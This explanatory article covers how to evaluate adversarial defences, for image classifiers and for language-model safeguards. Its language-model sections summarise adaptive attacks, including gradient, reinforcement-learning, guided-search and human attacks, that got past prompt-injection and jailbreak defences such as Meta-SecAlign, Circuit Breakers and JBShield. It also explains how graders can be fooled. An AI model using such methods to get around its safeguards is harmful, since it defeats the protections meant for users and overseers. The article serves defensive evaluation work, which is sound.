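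Zhou and colleagues tried to make their planted examples as hard to find as possible. Of the 260 they planted, 206 evaded both AutoAttack and PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. In one network with a budget of 0.5, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from an image that the network classified correctly. An attack that misses such a tiny region can still be useful against ordinary defences, so a positive control for attacks needs a reasonable level of difficulty.

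## Applying the checks to language-model defences

Language models face two main kinds of attack: jailbreaks, where the user tries to get output the model is meant to refuse, and prompt injections, where a third party plants instructions in what the model reads. An evaluator can't draw the usual budget curve for either, because text has no obvious equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker can change the input.

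### What changes when the input is text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers. An image attacker has to keep changes small because the correct label depends on the picture. Someone who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and gets the label "dog" hasn't fooled anything. A jailbreak has no such starting point. The model should not give out instructions for a weapon whatever the user types, so almost any text is a legitimate attack. (One exception is asking the model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied, which reveals no new weakness.)

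Searching for attacks is also harder. PGD can change a pixel slightly, but an attacker can't make a similarly small change to a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore has to test many candidate replacements. Nasr and colleagues note that it normally takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a string of 20 tokens, and they consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable.

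People are often better than algorithms at attacking language models, although algorithms easily beat people at attacking image classifiers. Many of the strongest attacks on language models come from experts working by trial and error, so an evaluator who runs only automated attacks may miss them.

Evaluators also have to decide whether each attack worked. For a classifier, they compare two labels. For a jailbreak, they have to judge whether free text is harmful, and they usually leave that to another language model, called a grader or judge. Prompt injections can be easier to score, because a program can check, for example, whether the model sent a forbidden email.

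Finally, developers often update commercial models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers are finally working on real security problems, which were always going to be messier than small pixel changes. They accept that attacks on ill-defined problems can be worth demonstrating when the harm is clear. For scientific progress, though, they prefer narrower problems that researchers can define exactly, for example by limiting the length of the attacker's text.

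### What can serve as the budget

When there is no distance to limit, an evaluator can instead limit the attacker's attempts, queries, computation and length. An attempt is a finished input that the attacker submits as an attack. A query is any call to the defended system, including calls made while the attacker is still searching. Computation covers everything the attacker runs, including other models that write or score candidates. Length is the number of tokens the attacker controls.

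The limit on the length of the attack text is the budget most like ε. Any text allowed under a limit of 20 tokens is also allowed under a limit of 40, so the budget check works as it does for images, with a separate search at each limit.

A curve over the number of attempts needs more careful reading, because success within k attempts usually means the share of tasks on which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. A later failure can't cancel an earlier success, so the curve can't fall as k grows, and its rise isn't evidence that the attack is working properly. The same is true of an image curve that carries over results from smaller budgets.

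Separate runs are more informative. If a new search with 400 queries breaks fewer tasks than an independent one with 100, the larger budget was probably wasted. A small difference may be luck, since language models usually generate text partly at random. The evaluator can check for this by resubmitting each successful input several times.

The budget can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two published attacks, DeepInception and rewriting, on Vicuna, a small open model. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses from five separate searches. When each attack was allowed up to five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five searches to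 one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

The orderings between attackers also hold for text. An adaptive attacker can submit every prompt in a static attack set, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least as often as the static one. Extra knowledge of the defence can't lower the best attack's success rate either. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a prompt-injection defence, their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

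The two ends of the curve are less useful than they are for images. With no attack, the success rate may already be above zero, because some models answer undisguised harmful requests. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna answered 24% of them, according to one grader. At the other end, even an unlimited attacker may never succeed, for example if the model refuses every request. Such a model is useless, so evaluators also need to measure how well the defended model performs ordinary tasks.

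### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose each attempt on a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the chance of success within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If instead 1% of tasks break on every attempt and the other 99% never break, the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish these two systems, although a persistent attacker would succeed far more often against the first. The table adds an invented case between the two.

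| Attempts | Every task breaks 1% of the time | Half the tasks break 2% of the time, half never | 1% of tasks always break, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

#### Estimating the curve

An evaluator doesn't need a new experiment for each k. If n independent attempts on a task include c successes, the estimate for any k up to n is

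success within k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. For example, with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for 10 attempts is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19.1%. Putting the observed 2% straight into the first formula gives 18.3%, and that method is too low on average. The evaluator calculates the estimate for each task, then averages over the tasks.

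Averaging success rates across tasks before applying the first formula overestimates success whenever the tasks differ in difficulty, and the error can be large. In the last column of the table, the average success rate is 1%, so the formula gives 63% success within 100 attempts, when the true figure is 1%.

The estimator also assumes that attempts don't influence each other. In an adaptive search, each attempt builds on the last, so the evaluator can't shuffle them. The independent unit is then a whole search, so n counts complete searches.

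#### Predicting larger budgets

The estimator can't go beyond the n attempts actually made. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate by assuming that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, this leads to

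failure after N attempts ≈ (failure after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

The evaluator estimates α from the n attempts. A small α means many tasks have a success probability close to zero, so the overall success rate rises slowly with more attempts. If 40% of tasks survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000.

With 100 attempts per task, this method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But it assumes that every task breaks eventually, because a beta distribution can't give a group of tasks a success probability of exactly zero. If some tasks are unbreakable, its predictions for far more attempts than were tested will be too high.

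Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks works better can change as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the prompt did worse than a more elaborate one on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

#### Comparing like with like

Published comparisons don't always give each attack the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for GCG. Their attack was allowed 392 responses per request, while GCG was allowed only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%.

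Huang and colleagues' attack varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under most settings. As the output became more random, though, more requests succeeded at least once in 49 responses. Many requests had become less likely to succeed on any one response, but others had gone from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 responses.

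An attack that makes many attempts should have to beat repeating the unaltered request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with increased sampling randomness, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each, the best reached 88% on the same model, although with a different grader. The 83% is high partly because many of the "harmful" requests were fairly innocent. Of the ten about politics, only one asked for something that clearly broke the developer's policy.

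Some evaluations count an attack as successful if at least one of k attempts works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable the attack is. This rate falls as k grows. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the success rate over five attempts is 97% when one success is enough and 3% when all five must succeed. Defenders usually need the first number, because an attacker can ignore failed attempts.

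### Attempt curves for 2026 models

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

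If all tasks had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Reaching that rate took 200 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others, or repeated attempts on the same task tended to fail together. Readers given only the single-attempt figure could not have seen this pattern or how large the risk from a persistent attacker was.

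Five months later, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted figures for newer models on a different benchmark. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5 with a single attempt, and 5.5% and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, the 15-attempt rates would have been 7.2% and 3.0%. If a few tasks had always broken and the rest never had, the rates would have stayed at 0.5% and 0.2%. The results are much closer to the first case, so further attempts would probably have broken more tasks.

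On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude models were clearly more robust in these results, but Anthropic was reporting on its own products. The two sets of figures also don't show how much Claude improved between February and July, because they come from different tasks and different numbers of attempts.

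### Errors by the grader

A grader can miss real successes or count failures as successes. If the true success rate is a, then on average

measured rate = t·a + f·(1 − a)

where t is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a grader can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. If t is 90% and f is 30% for one system, its measured rate is 60%. If t is 76% and f is 16% for the other, its measured rate is 46%.

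Repeated attempts magnify false positives. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its responses. By the same arithmetic as before, the reported success rate within 100 attempts will be 63%, all of it grader error.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three graders on 50 harmful requests, using attacks that included one in uncommon languages. The first grader, a keyword check, counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model, Qwen3, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

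| Test | Keyword check | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon-language attack on three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Unaltered requests to Llama 2, 100 responses each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The uncommon-language attack ranked first of eight under the keyword check and last under Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

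In the repetition test, graders counted some incoherent responses containing words from the request as successes. An informal reading by hand found successes for about 42% of requests, so even Qwen3's 50% may be slightly high. Still, Llama 2 had refused all 50 requests when it gave only one response to each, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the next time.

The graders differed in more than strictness. For DeepInception, the success rate was zero according to the trained classifier and 37.3% according to Qwen3. To find out which grader is wrong, an evaluator needs people to label a sample of responses, with enough from each attack and each model to show whether the graders' errors vary across them.

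An automated attack makes grader errors worse, because it searches for whatever raises its score. Nasr and colleagues warn that graders are machine-learning models that an attack can fool. In one of their experiments, the attacker learned to get high scores by exploiting a known quirk of language models, so those scores revealed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

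A grader can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues describe a defence whose output filter resembles the grader. The filter blocks the responses that the grader would have flagged, and the harmful responses it lets through are often ones that the grader misses too. The measured attack success rate could therefore be close to zero while real attacks still work. Using a different grader for the final count reduces this problem, as long as it doesn't miss the same kinds of harmful response.

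### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, covered 12 defences of four types. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used a separate filter to detect attacks, and some put a test in the system that attackers weren't supposed to know about. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

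The study used four kinds of attack: a gradient method, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model learned from its successes and failures, a search guided by a language model, and attacks written by people. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work.

Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached 98% against RPO, a defence based on an optimised prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to interrupt its own harmful output. The injection-resistant model Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% under static attacks, but the guided search reached 96% against it.

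The clearest comparison between static and adaptive attacks comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The static attack was a standard template included with the benchmark. The adaptive attack used a search that could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
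|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Results from a static attack need an undefended baseline. The static attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have shown a 0% attack success rate, including one that did nothing.

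Spotlighting appears to help GPT-5 Mini against the search, whose success rate fell from 75% to 47%. It made almost no difference to Gemini, and the search succeeded slightly more often against Meta-SecAlign with Spotlighting than without it. Nasr and colleagues think that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time. They may be right, but they didn't test this, and most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Several independent searches per task would be a better test than one longer search.

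The attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini is 81% with Protect AI and 75% without a defence. An attack that gets past a filter should also work without one, so the rate with Protect AI should not be higher. The difference may arise because the Protect AI figure leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible. With about 80 tasks, a six-point difference could also easily be chance.

PIGuard was the most robust defence on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Adjusting the filter to raise fewer false alarms may remove some of the apparent robustness.

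Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because an attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore doesn't show that every possible defence fails. However, the systems it left out work only for some kinds of task, and they make the agent less useful.

### People and search algorithms

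The competition and the guided search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining a defence, a model and a task. In each scenario, at least one person in the competition succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, using up to 800 queries on each.

The comparison favours the people, because many participants worked on each scenario independently, while the search had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of many different attackers than for the claim that a typical person beats an algorithm. The automated attacks also date from 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

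Even so, an evaluator who relied on the search alone would have recorded nine of the 29 scenarios as unbroken, although all nine were vulnerable.

The competition also produced success rates per submission, which are easy to misread. In the PromptGuard challenge, 9.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the filter and 23.8% worked with it, though the filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants chose how many prompts to submit and earned more points for shorter ones, so someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations, which would raise the rate. Beginners sending many poor prompts would lower it. Whether anyone succeeded, and after how many attempts, is a better measure of the defence.

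### The JBShield re-evaluation

A defence can fail an adaptive test even if its designers ran their own. JBShield looks inside a language model for signs that a prompt is both harmful and a jailbreak. One component detects such prompts, and another steers the model back towards a safe answer. Its designers reported 0% success for an adaptive version of GCG on Llama-3-8B, but they didn't describe that attack in detail or release its code.

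Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built a new adaptive attack for the same model. Across five configurations, it succeeded against the detector 46.2% of the time on average, and 53.4% with the most successful configuration. Against the full defence, with both components, the highest success rate was 30.7%. They also recalibrated the detector with five different amounts of data, and the attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the weakness didn't depend on one poor calibration.

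These rates count only the prompts for which the attack produced a candidate. The best configuration produced one for 88 of 100 prompts, and 53.4% of 88 is 47. The attack therefore succeeded on 47% of all 100 prompts against the detector and 27% against the full defence.

A simpler version of the attack, which ignored the detector, had succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. If Derya and Sunar had stopped there, their results would have seemed to confirm the original claim.

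They also propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), and attack it themselves with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. But the runs were limited to 600 steps and used 514.5 on average, so many probably reached the limit, and a longer search might succeed more often.

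RTV also missed 42% of the prompts in a test with PAIR, an existing jailbreak method that writes fluent text. The 7% figure isn't directly comparable, because it counts only prompts that also produced a harmful answer, and because PAIR works outside the threat model, which allows only added strings of tokens. A real attacker isn't bound by that limit, so 7% is a poor estimate of how often RTV would fail in practice.

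### What static tests are good for

Static attack sets are still useful because they take little effort to run and let a developer send exactly the same prompts to every new version of a model. If a prompt that used to fail starts working, something has changed for the worse. Human competitions and adaptive searches make versions harder to compare because the attacks differ each time.

Static prompts also represent a real kind of attacker, since many people who try to jailbreak a model copy a prompt from the internet and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks, even though none of the filters in their study withstood a determined attacker. A static test can measure that benefit if its prompts are recent and the defence's designers haven't trained it on them.

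If a static set of attacks has a high success rate, that is enough to show that the model is vulnerable, barring grader error, and no adaptive attack is needed. For example, old prompts succeeded on 35% of tasks against Llama 3.3 70B without a defence. A low rate supports only the claim that those particular attacks fail.

Evaluators can use the same static prompts to check an adaptive attack. If a static prompt succeeds on a task where the adaptive attack fails, the adaptive attack was too weak on that task, whatever its overall success rate. Adding the static prompts to the search's starting pool helps prevent this and takes little effort.

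## Deciding when to stop, reporting the result and judging a published evaluation

No number of failed attacks proves that a defence is robust, because an attack nobody has tried might still succeed. An evaluator could therefore go on testing for ever. But papers have deadlines, and companies have to decide whether to use a defence, so at some point the evaluator has to stop and publish.

The objection rules out proof, but an evaluator can still make a narrower claim, for example that a stated set of attacks, run properly, left 50% robust accuracy. That figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and how close it is likely to be depends on what the evaluator did before stopping.

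### Stopping rules

It is reasonable to stop when four conditions hold:

1. The evaluator has tested every written hypothesis about how the defence could fail, and can explain the results.
2. Every attack has converged, so doubling its steps, restarts or random draws breaks almost no further images.
3. The attack has passed a test with a known answer, such as the binarization test or a defence that others have already broken.
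4. People who didn't build the defence have had the code, the model and a reason to attack them.

Any new success in attacking the defence restarts the process. Zhang and colleagues improved their attack on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence several times, and accuracy fell each time, so stopping earlier would have overstated the defence's robustness.

An evaluator can easily meet the first condition by writing down very few hypotheses. As a partial remedy, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to look for earlier defences that resemble the new one and to try the attacks that broke them. They note that existing, unmodified attacks have broken many defences.

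The fourth condition may never be met, because it's possible that nobody will accept the invitation. An evaluator can publish once the other three are met, release everything and treat the claim as provisional. A defence that nobody has attacked in two years is no better supported than when it was published. Some researchers need little encouragement to attack a defence. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a defence from one of the four main security conferences before Carlini did.

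### RobustBench

The maintainers of RobustBench, the public ranking mentioned at the start, run a standard attack, AutoAttack, on every model. They also invite outsiders to submit results, and list a lower figure if someone has found one. According to its website, they started the ranking because more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness had appeared and it was still unclear which defences worked. In a snapshot from late 2020, the top CIFAR-10 model had 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255. The model's designers had reported that figure, and it was listed because it was lower than the 65.88% measured with AutoAttack.

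The maintainers restrict which models they accept rather than require adaptive attacks, which take a lot of time and which they think nobody can standardise. An entry must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output every time for a given input, and classify without running an optimisation. These restrictions keep out many of the defences that AutoAttack handles badly, such as the random ensemble that Boytsov and colleagues built to fool it.

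Designers can also tune their defences to pass a fixed test. Croce and colleagues therefore welcome external adaptive evaluations, especially where AutoAttack has flagged its result as possibly too high.

Reviewers can use the ranking to judge whether a claimed result is plausible. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 defended models listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which date from 2018 to 2024. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%, and the best model reached 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes another leading model, which reached 74% after training on 300 million generated images. A new paper that claims 90% at this budget without comparable effort needs unusually good evidence.

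### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the model's answer for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists at the budget. It is a lower bound, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If the two outer figures are close, the evaluator can stop, because no future attack can get below the certified one.

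#### How a certificate works

The cheapest certificates come from networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. For the ℓ2 distance, moving the input by a distance d changes the list of scores by at most L·d. The gap between the highest score and the runner-up can then shrink by at most √2·L·d, so the answer cannot change within

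certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. One has L = 1 and a gap of 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. The other is an ordinary network with a gap of 10.2, thirty times as large, but that gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A confident answer is therefore evidence of robustness only if L is known and small.

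To get a useful certificate, designers have to build the network to keep L small and train it to produce large gaps. If they instead calculate L for a finished network by multiplying the limits for each layer, the result is valid but usually so large that the certified radius is tiny.

A verifier can certify some networks without this design, but it often takes too long on large ones. A third method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the classifier's most common answer. It works with any classifier, but each answer requires many runs of the model, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

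#### What it costs

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured clean, attacked and certified accuracy on the same networks. They trained a "teacher" with ordinary adversarial training, then trained a "student" of the same design to imitate the teacher's outputs under attack while keeping the student easy to verify. The table also includes the best certified result in their comparison, from SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit, and the best model in Bunzel's analysis. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

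| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
| Best on RobustBench | 93.6% | 75.28% | not given |

The student's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so even a perfect attack could improve on AutoAttack by less than one point. The teacher looks more robust under attack, but its true figure could be anywhere up to 41.99%. (The "about 0%" means that the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.)

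Certification lowered the student's clean accuracy by almost 20 points. The drop is smaller at lower budgets. At 2/255, the student had 79.21% clean accuracy, about nine points below its teacher, and 65.08% certified accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods such as SortNet as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for certified accuracy at 8/255, but SortNet's 40.39% is about 35 points below the best attacked accuracy.

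That difference may be partly robustness that nobody can prove and partly adversarial examples that nobody has found. A user who needs a guarantee has to accept the lower figure. For most other purposes, the RobustBench model is the better choice because it makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary images and a good deal of testing supports its robustness.

#### What it leaves uncovered

A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable. If the model confidently classifies a frog as a deer, the certificate guarantees that it will still do so after any small change. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on test images, because their true labels are known, but a deployed system has no labels to check against. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a proof about one set of images doesn't extend to any other image. A Lipschitz network can compute a new certificate for each new input, but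 that certificate still guarantees only stability.

The proof also covers only one distance measure. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't rule out attacks that rotate the image. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count edits to the input, which would not cover a jailbreak written from scratch. They also know of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with certified radii comparable to those of image networks. A transformer's attention layers have no fixed Lipschitz constant.

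Finally, the program that issues the certificates can be wrong. A common method of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. If L is 2 and the program estimates 1.6, it reports a radius of 0.25 instead of 0.20. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that attackers could exploit errors in earlier certification programs. In one demonstration that Brau and colleagues describe, a program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier and formally verifying its code.

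### What to report

A reader should be able to check a robustness claim without writing to its authors. The table lists what that requires.

| Item | What to publish | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, including the distance used | Whether a later attack stays within the claim |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy without an attack, on the same images, with and without the defence | What the defence costs |
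| Raw budget curve | Separate runs at each budget, all on one fixed model | Whether the attack ever does worse with a larger budget |
| Attack settings | The loss, steps, step size, restarts and random draws, and how the evaluator chose them | Whether the attack could reach the whole budget and converge |
| Ablations | Clean and attacked accuracy for each variant, with the attack adapted to it | Which parts provide the robustness |
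| Code | The full defence and the attack | Whether the software does what the paper describes |
| Exact model | The trained weights behind the published figures | Whether others get the same result |

For a language-model defence, the report also needs to state the number of attempts and queries per task, the grader used and its measured error rates, and the version of the model on the day of the test.

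Most papers give clean accuracy for the defended model, but few give it for a comparable undefended one. A reader who sees only "87% clean accuracy" therefore can't tell how much accuracy the defence lost. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture and found that the defended ones were 7.59 points less accurate on average. For defences that can reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting clean accuracy against the rejection threshold.

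Accuracy figures for different attack budgets are easy to misread if the report doesn't say which model each one describes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network as 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, averaged over three random seeds. The table's caption doesn't specify whether the researchers tested the same networks at every budget or trained new ones for each. If they trained new ones, the four figures don't form a budget curve for any one model.

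An eight-page paper can't describe every detail of a defence, so Carlini and colleagues regard the source code as the definitive description. They ask for a single command that runs the whole defence on one input, because researchers often release only fast code for processing a full test set, which is harder for an attacker to adapt. They also warn that releasing a different model from the one in the paper is much less useful, since a new attack on it can't be compared directly with the published results.

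When a report compares a new defence with older ones, it should use the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each. If the original authors claimed 99% and a later attack reached 80%, the right figure is 80%.

#### The worst case for each image

An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and two attacks each leave 60 of them standing. A report that gave only the lowest total would put robust accuracy at 60%. The saved results for each image might show this:

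| | B fails | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 35 | 25 |
| A succeeds | 25 | 5 |

Each attack broke 30 images, but only five images were broken by both, so together the attacks broke 55 of the 90. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 35%. From each attack's total alone, a reader could work out only that accuracy against the two attacks combined was between 30% and 60%.

In symbols, let c be 1 if the model classifies an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let a(x) be the image that attack a makes from x. The evaluator should report

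average over images x of [ minimum over attacks a of c(a(x)) ]

and not

minimum over attacks a of [ average over images x of c(a(x)) ]

The second figure can never be lower than the first. Carlini and colleagues observe that the two are often close in practice, but not always. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares GRS and sAA, two attacks limited to changing a few pixels. Across all its CIFAR-10 tests, GRS succeeded in 455 cases where sAA failed, and failed in 263 where sAA succeeded. An evaluator who reported only the result for GRS, the stronger attack overall, would have counted those 263 cases as robust.

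The same method also gives each defence a single figure for all the attacks combined, which prevents unhelpful comparisons where one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

For language models, the evaluator can combine attacks task by task, but the attempts add up. If two attacks each make 100 attempts per task, the combined success rate is for an attacker who makes 200 attempts per task.

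### Reading the Sabre paper as a reviewer

Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Sabre filters an input to remove noise, then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. They claimed that it reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. Carlini found several signs in the paper that the evaluation was faulty, sent these criticisms to Diallo and Patras, and then published them with their reply.

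The clearest sign was a graph for MNIST. Carlini's paper gives Sabre's accuracy on it as about 93% at a budget of 0.5, where the grey-image limit is about 10%. (His blog post more cautiously says over 60%.) Diallo and Patras accepted that the limit is "theoretically sound", but replied that an attack might not find the necessary perturbation. They are right, but this means the graph is no evidence of robustness, because the attack failed to find a perturbation that certainly existed.

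Sabre also seemed to become more accurate under attack. On a set of recorded spoken words, it had 83.57% accuracy with no attack, 91.21% under FGSM, 95.40% under seven steps of PGD and 95.68% under twenty. Diallo and Patras explained that Sabre filters noisy inputs more strongly, so it cleans attacked recordings better than ordinary ones. That may be true, but the evaluation is still flawed. An attacker who submitted the original recording would do better than any of the attacks in the paper, as Carlini pointed out, so robust accuracy can't be higher than 83.57%.

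More steps should also have helped the attacker, but the model was more accurate against 100 steps of PGD than against the single step of FGSM. Diallo and Patras blamed standard attack code, which keeps changing an input after the model has misclassified it. Those further changes can undo a successful attack, and the fix is to keep the best input found along the way.

A reviewer who knew earlier work would also have noticed the baseline's low accuracy. The paper reported about 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where other researchers had found around 90%. Diallo and Patras said they had trained the baseline with seven steps of PGD instead of the usual 40. Even if that explains the whole difference, Sabre's improvement was measured against a weakened baseline.

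The evaluation of Sabre included no attack designed for it. Diallo and Patras took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each sample, and they left new attacks to future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss.

The missing ablation study is more disputed. Carlini listed it among the paper's omissions, but Diallo and Patras pointed to an appendix that reports tests of Sabre with and without its "non-core components". Those tests are ablations, but they remove only the non-core components, so they can't show what the core ones contribute.

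#### Four versions of the code

The attacks had failed because of a problem in the code, which none of these signs identified. Each time Carlini broke Sabre, its authors released a new version, and he broke that one too with a change of about one line to the attack.

| Version | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA replaced a useful gradient with a poor one | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
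| 2 | A new rounding step had a backwards gradient | Add BPDA | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
| 3 | Another rounding step had no gradient | Leave it out while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| 4 | Following the gradient raised accuracy | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

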